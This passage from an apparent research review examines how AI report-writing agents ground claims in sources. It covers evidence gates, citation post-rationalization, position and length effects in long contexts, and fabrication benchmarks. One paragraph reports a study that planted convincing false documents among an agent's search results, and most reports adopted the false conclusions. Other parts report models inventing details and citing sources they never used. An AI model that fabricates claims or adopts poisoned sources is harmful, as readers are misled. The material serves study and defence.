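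Training can also discourage guessing. Developers often train search agents by rewarding only correct answers, so a wrong guess scores no worse than declining. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, added a reward for declining, but a fixed reward worked badly. When they trained a model from scratch with a reward of 0.05 for declining and 1 for a correct answer, it declined 99.9% of questions.

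They therefore set the reward for each question according to p, the share of attempts that an earlier version of the model got right. Before adjustments during training, the reward for declining is

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1, and p has a minimum of 0.05. With γ at 0.2, a question that the model gets right half the time pays 0.13 for declining, so answering is the better bet. A question that it gets right 5% of the time pays 0.45, so declining is better.

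With this reward, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell slightly, from 55.2% to 52.9%. *KARL* (2026), which also trains models to decline to answer, reduced the hallucination rate by 38.6% for one model and 20.3% for another, and slightly raised accuracy.

These experiments used small models and short questions. Neither measured whether a model leaves out a single detail that its sources don't give, or states that they don't give it. A report writer usually needs to do this rather than decline a whole section.

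### A test on 25 business reports

In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, Chang (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short project drafts into reports of about 500 words. Chang mainly aimed to reduce needless disclaimers, but also examined unsupported facts. Another model assessed the reports.

When the model wrote directly from a draft, it did not overstate the draft's claims, although a separate count found two unsupported facts across the 25 reports. This result doesn't favour either position on restricting context. The context contained little besides the draft, as advocates of restriction would want, but the draft was also all the evidence there was.

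Adding reviewers' comments to the context caused a new problem, because the writer sometimes invented the details or concrete measures that reviewers asked for and presented them as established. In the bus report, if a reviewer asked how the city will train its mechanics, the writer might describe a training programme that nobody has planned. This supports restricting the context, because text that wasn't evidence led to unsupported claims. However, an extra source doesn't encourage the writer to invent details the way a request for them does.

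Chang then told the writer that its responses to comments must not go beyond what the existing material supported. The problem disappeared even though the comments were still in the context, which favours the third position.

Other instructions can increase unsupported claims. Telling the writer to avoid defensive writing cut the number of needless disclaimers from 59 to 7, but unsupported facts rose from 2 to 51. Chang also told a writer to ignore objections that readers were unlikely to raise, but the report still included one with an estimated probability of 10%. Leaving that objection out of the context would have been safer than telling the writer to ignore it.

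The final system combines isolation with instructions. One agent reviews the draft, another selects the useful comments, and a writer with a fresh context receives only those comments and the instruction about evidence. The assessor found no unsupported facts in the system's reports, which kept 93% of the drafts' claims, compared with 80% for direct writing. Because the system uses both methods, this result can't show how much each contributed.

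### How an evidence gate works

An evidence gate checks each claim before it appears in the report. It extracts the claims from a draft, such as "an electric bus lasts fifteen years" and "electric buses lose a third of their range in winter," and looks for a source record that matches each one. No record gives a lifespan, so the gate deletes the first claim. Source 6 supports the second, but only for one trial in January, so the gate revises the sentence to say so. The gate keeps any claim that its source fully supports.

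Konate, Akewar and colleagues (2026), in *REPORT-OPS*, built a strict version for reports on high-performance computing, using records from a single US supercomputing centre. Before searching, the system lists the evidence the request requires. It then converts what it finds into records that specify the machine, the measure, the unit, the period and the type of source. A record can support a claim only if all of these fit the claim. For example, an official report can establish a machine's availability in a given month, but a staff discussion can't.

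A language model drafts the claims, and automated checks sort them into four groups. Supported claims stay, and qualified claims stay if the report states their limits. Contradicted claims may appear only as rejected explanations, and the system deletes unsupported ones. One test request is for the name of the user whose faulty program caused an outage. The records show the type of program but no user, so the correct response is that the evidence does not identify the user.

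Konate and colleagues compared five versions of the system using three writing models. In the table below, the pass rate is the share of reports that averaged at least 80 out of 100 from two judge models. Claim-support precision is the share of assessed claims that were either supported by valid evidence or presented as permitted, qualified inferences. Among requests that needed a qualified answer or a refusal, false completion is the share that received an unqualified answer.

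| Version | Pass rate | Claim-support precision | False completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieved records | 4.43% | 24.86% | 75.99% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 6.43% | 23.55% | 97.44% |
| Ordinary retrieval, answer checked afterwards | 7.02% | 25.61% | 89.75% |
| REPORT-OPS without the gate | 70.42% | 40.58% | 82.05% |
| REPORT-OPS with the gate | 68.63% | 90.06% | 76.92% |

The gate more than doubled claim-support precision, and the small fall in the pass rate was not statistically significant. This is good evidence for checking claims. Without the gate, most reports satisfied the judges even though fewer than half of the assessed claims had valid support, which is another reason not to treat a high quality score as a sign of accuracy.

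But adding a check after ordinary retrieval raised precision by only about two points. The gate worked in a system that already had structured records and rules about which sources could support which claims. Even with the gate, about ten of the 13 requests that called for a qualified answer or a refusal because evidence was incomplete still received an unqualified answer.

The test also had only 68 requests, and the researchers wrote both the initial rules and the reference answers, so the scoring may favour the distinctions that the gate enforces. The main results do not include the number of supported claims per report, so some of the gain could come from making fewer claims. Many claims in a research report would also be hard to match in this way because, like "Winter range is the main obstacle to electric buses", they have no unit or reporting period.

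*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) used longer reports from DeepResearch Bench to test a verifier agent that checks every stage of the work. Citation accuracy was 87.5% with the verifier and 30.3% without it. Effective citations also rose from 4.8 to 9.6 per task, so the system did not improve by citing less. However, the system finished only 68 of the 100 tasks without the verifier, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks. The verifier's feedback also led the system to run more than twice as many searches, and better sources could explain part of the gain.

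The benefit of correcting failed claims may shrink as models improve. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), which checks written summaries of structured data, a repair step helped the smallest model most and a frontier model only slightly.

Checkers make mistakes too. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, GPT-5 accepted a legal citation with a quotation about reading statements in context, even though the cited page discussed competition among casinos in Atlantic City. A simple text search would have caught this error, so it makes sense to have ordinary software check quotations and numbers where possible.

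A check can also fail because a source is wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted convincing documents with false conclusions among an agent's search results. Without any defence, 60–76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. An instruction to verify evidence lowered this to 37–57%, and checking each claim in the finished report lowered it to 20–58%. The checker searched the same contaminated collection as the writer.

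### Whether a cited source produced the claim

The main objection to relying on checks is that a model can write a sentence from memory and then find a page that agrees with it. If source 9 states that lithium is the lightest metal, a checker will approve a citation to it, even if the model never used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also influenced what the model wrote. Their term for answering first and finding a source afterwards is post-rationalization.

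The researchers tested this with Command R+, a model its developer trained to write answers with citations. They copied a short phrase from the model's answer into another document and asked the question again. The model cited that document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but the model had not previously cited it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a more controlled version on a smaller model. In one example, the model correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When they inserted four words from that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations switched in this way, compared with 3% on a set based on other web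 pages. Three search agents trained from the same model to give correct answers did no better overall.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the words of the claim. The test shows that citations can follow matching words, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

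van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B. Its decision to add a citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. They argue that this process can run alongside the one that produces the answer, rather than depending on it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a more direct test in *Cited but Unused*. They changed a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages, then repeated the question. A model that still gave the original value must have relied on memory. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could classify. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these remembered claims had a citation.

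The rate did not change significantly when the number of passages varied from one to ten. This suggests that giving a writer fewer sources wouldn't stop it from relying on memory, so the objection to checking doesn't support restriction.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at distinguishing remembered claims from other claims. They argue that no support check can do so, because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. That is a fair description of normal use, but in their experiment the edits had removed the original value from every passage, so no passage supported the remembered claims. The checkers missed this. Directly comparing the numbers in the claims with those in the passages would have revealed it.

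Defenders of checking can reply that readers need a claim to be supported, wherever the writer got it. Someone who doubts the sentence about lithium can open source 9 and confirm it, so the claim is supported under the definition used here. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, recommend adding or verifying citations after drafting as the first choice for high-stakes uses, because this covers more claims with competitive accuracy. They prefer citing during writing when precision matters most.

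This reply is convincing when the sources agree. But suppose the model takes a 300-kilometre range from its training data, and the same figure appears in the manufacturer's brochure. A checker that looks only for support will approve the figure, although the trial in source 6 contradicts it. To catch the contradiction, the checker must also look for evidence against the claim, as REPORT-OPS does, so it needs access to all twelve sources even if the writer had only four.

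## Whether longer input makes models use evidence worse

Advocates of restricted writing argue that a model makes worse use of the evidence it needs when its context also holds evidence it doesn't need. This is hard to test because adding sources changes four things at once. Suppose each source in the bus report is 3,000 tokens long, and the writer of the winter section gets all twelve sources instead of only sources 5 to 8. Its evidence grows from 12,000 tokens to 36,000. The number of documents rises from four to twelve, and source 6, the January trial, moves from second to sixth. The other documents, which were all about winter range before and are now mostly about prices and charging, also become less similar to source 6.

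If the writer then misses the January figure, any of these changes could be the reason. Researchers can separate them by changing one and keeping the other three the same. They can test position by reordering the same twelve documents so that source 6 comes first, sixth or last. They can test the number of documents by comparing twelve short documents with four long ones of the same total length. They can test length by padding the context with blank spaces, which add tokens but no information. They can test similarity by swapping the surplus documents for others of the same length that resemble source 6 more or less closely.

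### Position, from 2023 to 2026

The lost-in-the-middle effect takes its name from *Lost in the Middle*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023). They gave models real questions, each with a set of Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search had found for the same question. The researchers then changed only the position of the passage with the answer.

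Models did best when the passage containing the answer came near the beginning or end of the input. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the passage was in the middle. In a second task, models had to find the value listed beside a given key in a long file. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly at every position, but no model handled every position equally well in both tasks. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) extended the experiment to questions that require several facts, and the effect remained.

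*HELMET* (2024) found a different pattern in longer inputs. It placed a fact at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. "Lost in the middle" therefore describes only some of the results, and the safest position for evidence seems to be near the end.

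Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 2023 design with newer models. They placed the passage with the answer at five positions among 20 passages and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between a model's scores at its best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, and 2.1 for both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2. In Arabic, the gap was above 6 points for the two DeepSeek models but 1.2 for GPT-5.2.

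A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500. The measure compares the best of five results with the worst, so chance would produce some gap even if position had no effect. Most models still did slightly better when the evidence was at the start or end of the input, but for the largest models the effect in English is now too small to matter much.

However, this test was easier than the original because Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with random passages from the same dataset. A model can rule out a random passage more easily than one that a search returned for the question. The result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would do equally well with 19 search results, which are closer to what a report writer has.

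Accuracy was more even across positions when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which this reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. When it answered directly, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them and to pick out the most relevant document in 28%. Both problems are common in report writing, so reasoning before drafting a section may help too.

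*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on the original questions and passages. The model answered 52.5% of questions correctly when the needed passage came first and between 32.5% and 40% when it came anywhere else, including last. There were only 40 questions, so the difference is five to eight answers. This suggests that small models still have the problem, but it is weak evidence of exactly how accuracy varies with the passage's position.

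Moving the task itself has much larger effects. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of the context. They filled the remaining space with other maths problems with their solutions, other problems without solutions, or unrelated news and encyclopedia articles. The table shows accuracy at 8,000 tokens for the four newest models they tested, with 50 problems per figure.

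| Model | Among solved problems, at the end | Among solved problems, in the middle | Among unsolved problems, at the end | Among unsolved problems, in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 98% | 98% | 78% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98% | 90% | 100% | 44% |

When the task was surrounded by solved problems, the newer models mostly no longer showed the effect, even at 64,000 tokens. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was the exception, dropping 32 points at that length, but its predecessor had fallen from 96% to 8%. When the surrounding problems were unsolved, all four newer models still did much worse at every length with the task in the middle. Three of the four had reasoning switched on, so reasoning didn't prevent the drop, although it seemed to in the passage test.

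The most likely explanation is that the models lost track of which problem to solve. When the task was in the middle of the input, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. When Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the task at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal accuracy at 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models they checked recovered only partly. When the filler was unrelated articles, the task's position had almost no effect on most of the older models.

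The sources given to a model writing a report seldom contain competing tasks, and the section's instructions can come after them. These results therefore support putting the instructions last more than they support removing sources. They do matter when the context includes outlines or instructions for other sections, because those are competing tasks.

The lost-in-the-middle effect persists in small models, and in large ones when the context contains many similar tasks. It has nearly disappeared in the largest models when the task is to find one passage among 20 mostly unrelated ones. If a system uses one of these models, where evidence sits in the context is no longer a strong reason on its own to restrict what the writer sees.

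### Length without distraction

Evidence may be harder to use in a long input even when it is in a good position. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether this happens when the model can find everything it needs. They split short problems that models usually solve into evidence and a question. For a maths problem, the evidence was the description and the question came at the end. They then inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of essays between the two.

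Du and colleagues checked separately whether each model could still find the evidence by telling it to copy out the evidence and question exactly. One wrong character counted as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B passed this check on 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems extended to 30,000 tokens, as many as with the short versions. Yet its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%. Across their experiments, they report that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information.

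The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. In one example, they told a model that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46, then added 25,000 spaces before asking for x3. The model correctly worked out that x2 is 100, but three steps later it wrote that it had no value for x2 and could not answer. With 30,000 spaces, the performance of the two small open models, Llama and Mistral 7B, fell by at least 7% on every task.

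Next, they masked the filler, setting the attention weight on its tokens to zero so that the model computed its answer from the evidence and question alone. The only remaining difference from the short version was that the position numbers of the evidence and question were further apart. Accuracy still fell. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score dropped from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming problems and from 97% to 47% on adding three numbers from a list. The smallest drop for either model was 7.9 points.

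The distance between the evidence and the question could explain the masking result, so the researchers ran another test with the spaces first and the evidence immediately before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, so neither distraction nor distance explains the whole loss. Du and colleagues suggest that training biases models toward certain positions in the input, which would make them less reliable at others.

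Larger commercial models did much better in the test with spaces. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly and lost 7 points on maths problems and 1 on multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths problems. The reported range of 13.9% to 85% doesn't cover these results. A Claude model reportedly lost 68 points on multiple-choice questions, but its published scores on two other tasks are identical at every length, so its data may contain an error.

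The most useful finding for report writing is probably that the small models could still copy their evidence almost perfectly at lengths where they could no longer reason from it. A writer with a long context might therefore correctly state how much range the buses lose in January but miscalculate how many extra buses the city needs. Du and colleagues didn't test this on prose, and all their models date from 2025 or earlier.

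### Reciting the evidence first

In the proposed remedy, the model first copies the relevant evidence from the long input. It then answers the question in a second call that contains only the question and the copied evidence. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays inserted, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Some of that gain may be unrelated to length. The same procedure raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove, perhaps because the model processes the evidence again after copying it. The gains were also much smaller for GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the more realistic task of answering questions that required facts from several documents. Its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000.

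Recitation is a form of restriction in which the model chooses its own evidence after reading everything. WebWeaver's writer also requests extracts before each section, but it hasn't read everything first. In the bus report, a model that first copied out every passage relevant to winter range could find the brochure's claim of 300 kilometres, even though a planner had filed the brochure under prices. Recitation requires an extra pass through all the sources for each section.

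The second step cannot use evidence that the first step misses. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs accurate retrieval. They left the small open models out of the multi-document test because those models failed to retrieve the evidence and so answered worse with the method than without it.

### The number of documents

Twelve sources might be harder to use than four even if they contain no more text. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Documents, Same Length*, using questions that require combining facts from different documents. They varied only the number of documents, keeping the total length and the position of the relevant information constant. More documents made the task significantly harder, and they conclude that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long text.

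A restricted-writing system that cuts web pages into short extracts shortens its context but may increase the number of separate items in it. Forty extracts from four sources could be harder to combine than the four full sources.

In their re-run on Gemma-3-4B, Ghaffari and colleagues found that the number of passages had almost no effect on accuracy. They kept the needed passage first and increased the total from 10 to 20 to 30, which also made the input longer. Accuracy was 55%, 52.5% and 55%, a difference of one question out of 40. The two findings are compatible, because a model that can answer from the first passage has little need for the others. A section that compares several sources is more like the questions in Levy and colleagues' test.

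Effects may also appear only at greater lengths. In another experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 100 questions, each of which required two paragraphs from different documents. They added unrelated paragraphs to create contexts ranging from 4,000 tokens (about 29 documents) to 512,000 tokens (about 3,700 documents). GPT-4.1 answered 66% of questions correctly at 4,000 tokens and 65% at 32,000, but only 59% at 128,000 and 57% at 512,000. WebWeaver's evidence averaged 67,000 tokens, which is between the 32,000 at which accuracy was still steady and the 128,000 at which it had dropped. Because length and document count rose together, the experiment can't show which caused the drop.

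They also offer a mathematical reason to expect a gradual decline. Suppose a model gives each piece of text a score for how relevant it looks. The needed passage has a score no higher than some limit, and each of N irrelevant pieces has a random score. As N grows, the highest of the random scores rises, so an irrelevant piece becomes more likely to beat the needed one. If the random scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their maximum is roughly

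σ√(2 ln N).

This grows slowly, from about 2.1σ with 10 irrelevant pieces to about 3.0σ with 100 and about 3.7σ with 1,000. Only text that could plausibly pass for the answer counts toward N. In a simpler test, Gemma-3-4B found a secret code among filler sentences every time, even with 400 of them. The formula rests on strong assumptions, and attention weights in two small models did not follow a normal distribution. But it explains how thousands of documents could do some harm while a few dozen unrelated ones do almost none.

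### Why position matters at all

*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes that the lost-in-the-middle effect occurs because training doesn't sufficiently teach models that important information can be anywhere in the context. To correct this, the researchers wrote questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens within contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They trained Mistral 7B on these questions and report that it lost much less information in the middle. If they are right, developers can fix most of the problem through training, which fits the small gaps in the largest recent models.

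Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the structure of language models makes them favor the beginning and end of their input even before training. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model updates every token using a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. Before training, the weights are nearly equal, so for the tenth token, each of the first ten has a weight of about one tenth.

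With one layer, the last token draws equally on the whole text. With two, it draws on an average of averages. The first token contributes to every one of those averages, while a token halfway through contributes only to the later ones. After H layers, the influence of a token at position x, where x runs from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end, is

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!.

With two layers, a token 1% of the way through the text has an influence of 4.6, where 1 would be an even share. A token at the halfway point has 0.69, and one at the end has almost none. More layers make the contrast stronger.

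The formula so far favours only the beginning of the input. Residual connections help the end, because they carry each token's own information forward from layer to layer and add the averages to it. This gives the last token a direct route to the output. Tokens in the middle have neither this route nor the many indirect routes that the first tokens have.

Chowdhury tested the prediction on an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, using texts of 2,048 tokens. The measured influence of each position matched the predicted ranking almost exactly. Removing the component that encodes each token's position barely changed the result, which rules out the popular explanation that this component causes the pattern, at least before training. In the trained model, the ends of the text still had far more influence than the middle, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence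 rose from about 100 to about 1,000.

The derivation shows less about trained models than it might seem to. It measures how much a small change to each token would alter the model's internal state at the end of the text, not whether the model answers correctly. The formula also leaves out that training teaches a model to direct its attention by content, and the trained Qwen2 had already developed sharp peaks of influence at the boundaries between documents. Chowdhury states that the bias may not be insurmountable, but also calls the effect "a structural inevitability" in the paper's conclusion. GPT-5.2's nearly level accuracy counts against that stronger claim, as do the *HELMET* results, in which models often did worst with facts at the start, where the formula predicts great influence.

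A third idea is that attention sinks explain why models favour the beginning of their input. Attention weights must add up to one, so when part of a model has nothing relevant to attend to, its weight still has to go somewhere, usually to the first token. However, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, found that sink size and the preference for certain positions varied independently in four models. Those models had only about a million parameters each, so larger ones may differ.

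### What a shorter context can lose

If length does some harm, shortening the context should help, as long as the needed evidence stays in. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested two ways of cutting a context to a quarter of its length. One removed the middle regardless of its content, and the other removed only text that wasn't needed for the answer. In the main test, BABILong, a model answers a question about simple facts about people, rooms and objects that are scattered through passages from books. Each figure below comes from the same 240 questions, and the two full-context figures come from separate runs.

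| Model | Full context | Middle removed | Only surplus removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6%, 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3%, 32.5% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7%, 72.5% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1%, 93.3% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the middle of the context lowered every model's score because it deleted at least one needed fact in more than 99% of the questions. A researcher who shortened contexts this way could wrongly conclude that models need long inputs, when the result shows only that they need the evidence.

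Removing only the surplus significantly helped the two weaker models and made little difference to the stronger ones. Arjmandi attributes this to the stronger models already scoring as high as they could. That is plausible for GPT-5.5 but less so for Opus 4.7, which still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. On one of the three question types, Opus scored 90% with no added text and 40% with 32,000 added tokens. Cutting those contexts to a quarter of their length left its score at 35%. These figures come from only 20 questions each, but they suggest that a moderate amount of surplus text can do as much harm as a large amount. If so, removing most of the surplus might not be enough.

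The second test, GraphWalks, had inputs of about 68,000 tokens, almost the same length as WebWeaver's average store of evidence. A model had to follow links through a long list of connections. Removing the irrelevant connections made no statistically significant difference for any of the four models. This is evidence that surplus material does not generally make models much worse at that length, although a list of connections is very different from a collection of web pages.

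These cuts also relied on knowing in advance what the answer required, which a planner writing an outline doesn't know. Even with that knowledge, a cut could keep too little. In a test on long conversations, Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower after a cut that kept every exchange identified as necessary, which Arjmandi attributes to the loss of useful context in the surrounding conversation. And when a question requires counting items across the whole input, nothing can be cut.

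Ghaffari and colleagues used an ordinary keyword search to select the 16 documents that best matched the wording of each question given to GPT-4.1. At 512,000 tokens, the search missed at least one needed paragraph in 21% of cases. When it found both needed paragraphs, GPT-4.1 answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 60% on the same questions with everything in its context. The missed paragraphs cancelled out most of this benefit, so overall accuracy was 59% with the selection and 57% without it. Selecting 192 documents instead of 16 reduced the misses to 7% and raised accuracy to 64%, a gain just short of statistical significance. For restricted writing, this suggests assigning evidence generously, since even 192 documents came to only about 25,000 tokens.

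### Wrong answers and unsupported claims

Nearly all these experiments measure whether an answer is correct, not whether the sources support it. A writer that overlooks source 6 might leave out winter range, say that none of the sources measured it, or supply a figure from memory. A question-answering test would count all three as failures, but leaving out winter range adds no unsupported claim. A model can also answer correctly from memory without using the passage.

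In Du and colleagues' example, the model wrongly stated that the value of x2 was missing, but it didn't invent a number. The models in Zhang and colleagues' test often gave the answer to a neighbouring problem, which is more like putting a winter range figure in the cost section. Measuring how often a model fills such a gap with a claim found in no source requires a separate test, with questions that the documents don't answer.

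## Whether extra documents make models assert things the sources do not say

A person can tell that a model invented an answer only if they know the fact appears nowhere in its documents. They could search the twelve bus sources for a lifespan in an afternoon, but they could not search several hundred web pages for each of a thousand questions.

### Documents built from a database

Roig's method, RIKER, avoids the search by starting with a database of made-up facts, such as which landlord let a building to which tenant, at what rent and from what date. A program then turns each entry into a lease, using templates rather than a language model, and varies the order of the sections, the standard clauses and the formality of the language. Names and relationships stay consistent across documents, as they would in a real company's files.

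The database also records which clauses each lease lacks, so Roig can ask questions that the documents don't answer. Some are about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, and others are about an optional detail that a particular lease omits. Any specific answer is wrong, so a program can score the replies without a judge model. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions to which a model gives a specific answer.

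A question about a missing detail is closer to what happens in a report, where the writer might look for a bus's lifespan in a price list that doesn't give one. It also allows a different mistake, because a model can copy a missing deposit from the next lease, whereas it has to make up the rent of a tenant who doesn't exist. Roig's published rates combine the two kinds of question, so they don't show how many answers were invented and how many came from a neighbouring document.

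### Thirty-five models at three lengths

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran this test on 35 open-weight (downloadable) models. All 35 answered questions on about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also did so at 128,000 tokens, and 11 at 200,000. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. The rates below are each model's lowest at any temperature, so ordinary use would probably produce higher ones.

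The lowest fabrication rate of any model was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. Roig concludes that context length is the strongest driver of increased fabrication. But the first two rates belong to GLM 4.5, which Roig did not run at 200,000 tokens, and the third belongs to Qwen3 Next, which already had a rate of 7.04% at the shortest length. Only two of the seven models that stayed below 10% at 32,000 tokens took part in the longest test, so the lowest rate would probably have risen even if context length had no effect.

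Following individual models gives a fairer picture. The table shows seven of them, chosen for their variety.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not run |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
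| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not run |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.44% | 52.22% | 52.09% |

When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the rate of invented answers to unanswerable questions rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven, with a median rise of 3.8 points. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested had a higher rate than at 32,000, and the median rise was 9.6 points. GLM 4.6 was by far the worst case, inventing answers to about one unanswerable question in 14 at the shortest length and more than two in three at the longest.

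Roig discounts three of the seven falls in fabrication rate because those models did poorly on the whole test. That is reasonable for Llama 3.2 1B, which answered little more than a quarter of all questions correctly at either length. But poor performance doesn't explain the fall of almost six points for GLM 4.7, which ranked seventh of 26 for overall accuracy at 128,000 tokens. GLM 4.7 then did much worse at 200,000, so results at one length don't reliably predict results at the next.

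The differences between models were also much larger than the change in most models' rates as context grew. At 32,000 tokens, the rates ranged from 1.19% to 78.27%. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, only one model's rate changed by more than 15 points, and it fell. A developer who wants fewer invented claims would usually gain more by switching models than by cutting the context from 128,000 tokens to 32,000.

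These results support restricted writing at very long lengths, but are weaker evidence for typical reports. WebWeaver's evidence averages 67,000 tokens, which is between the two shorter lengths tested, where most models changed by a few points. Roig tested nothing below 32,000 tokens, so the effect of cutting a writer's evidence from 67,000 tokens to three or four thousand is unclear. The longer contexts also contained more documents of the same kind, so length, number of documents and number of similar facts increased together.

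Roig didn't vary the instructions either. In an experiment described earlier, telling models to stay within their material sharply reduced unsupported claims. The same instruction might also have lowered the median model's rate in Roig, which was about 25% at 32,000 tokens.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses and could benefit if its customers worry about invented answers. Automatic scoring limits how much that interest could affect the results, and Roig has promised to release the raw outputs. The tests were run around Christmas 2025 and included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

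Signal65, a technology testing firm that lent Roig the servers, later ran the same kind of test on newer models. Its *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and several others kept their overall accuracy above 94% at 200,000 tokens, compared with 82.68% for the best model in Roig's test at that length. Roig's scores imply that about a third of the questions had no answer in the documents. If Signal65 kept that mix, a model with 94% overall accuracy invented answers to at most about 18% of those questions, even if all its mistakes were of that kind. The true rates are probably well below that, so a collapse like GLM 4.6's is not inevitable at this length.

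### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Roig's figures show that a model can be good at finding facts and still often make up an answer when a fact is missing. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90.18% of questions about a single document but had a fabrication rate of 49.50%. GLM 4.5 Air had a similar accuracy of 91.47%, with a fabrication rate of 3.37%.

The ability to find facts in documents is partly related to the ability to avoid inventing them. All seven models with fabrication rates below 10% also found more than 91% of the facts that were there. But Llama 4 Maverick found 96.73% of the facts and invented answers to 28.08% of the unanswerable questions. A developer who chose it for its accuracy in long documents would discover this weakness only by asking about things the documents leave out.

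Larger models don't reliably fabricate less. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the fabrication rate was about 40% with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. Roig suspects that the developers of the best models trained them specifically not to invent answers, but the study didn't test how training affected the results.

### Five newer models and no inventions

A second study, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026), had a very different result. It used a fictional encyclopedia of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, again generated by a program rather than a language model. Five models answered questions on portions of it, which ranged from about 2,000 tokens up to 128,000 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, and up to 512,000 for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

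Eliav asked three kinds of question. Recall questions were about a fact in the text, such as the name of a system's star. Absent-fact questions were about a detail the text never gave for a particular system, guild or creature. In false-premise questions, Eliav stated a wrong figure and asked the model to confirm it, for instance that a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gave 412,000.

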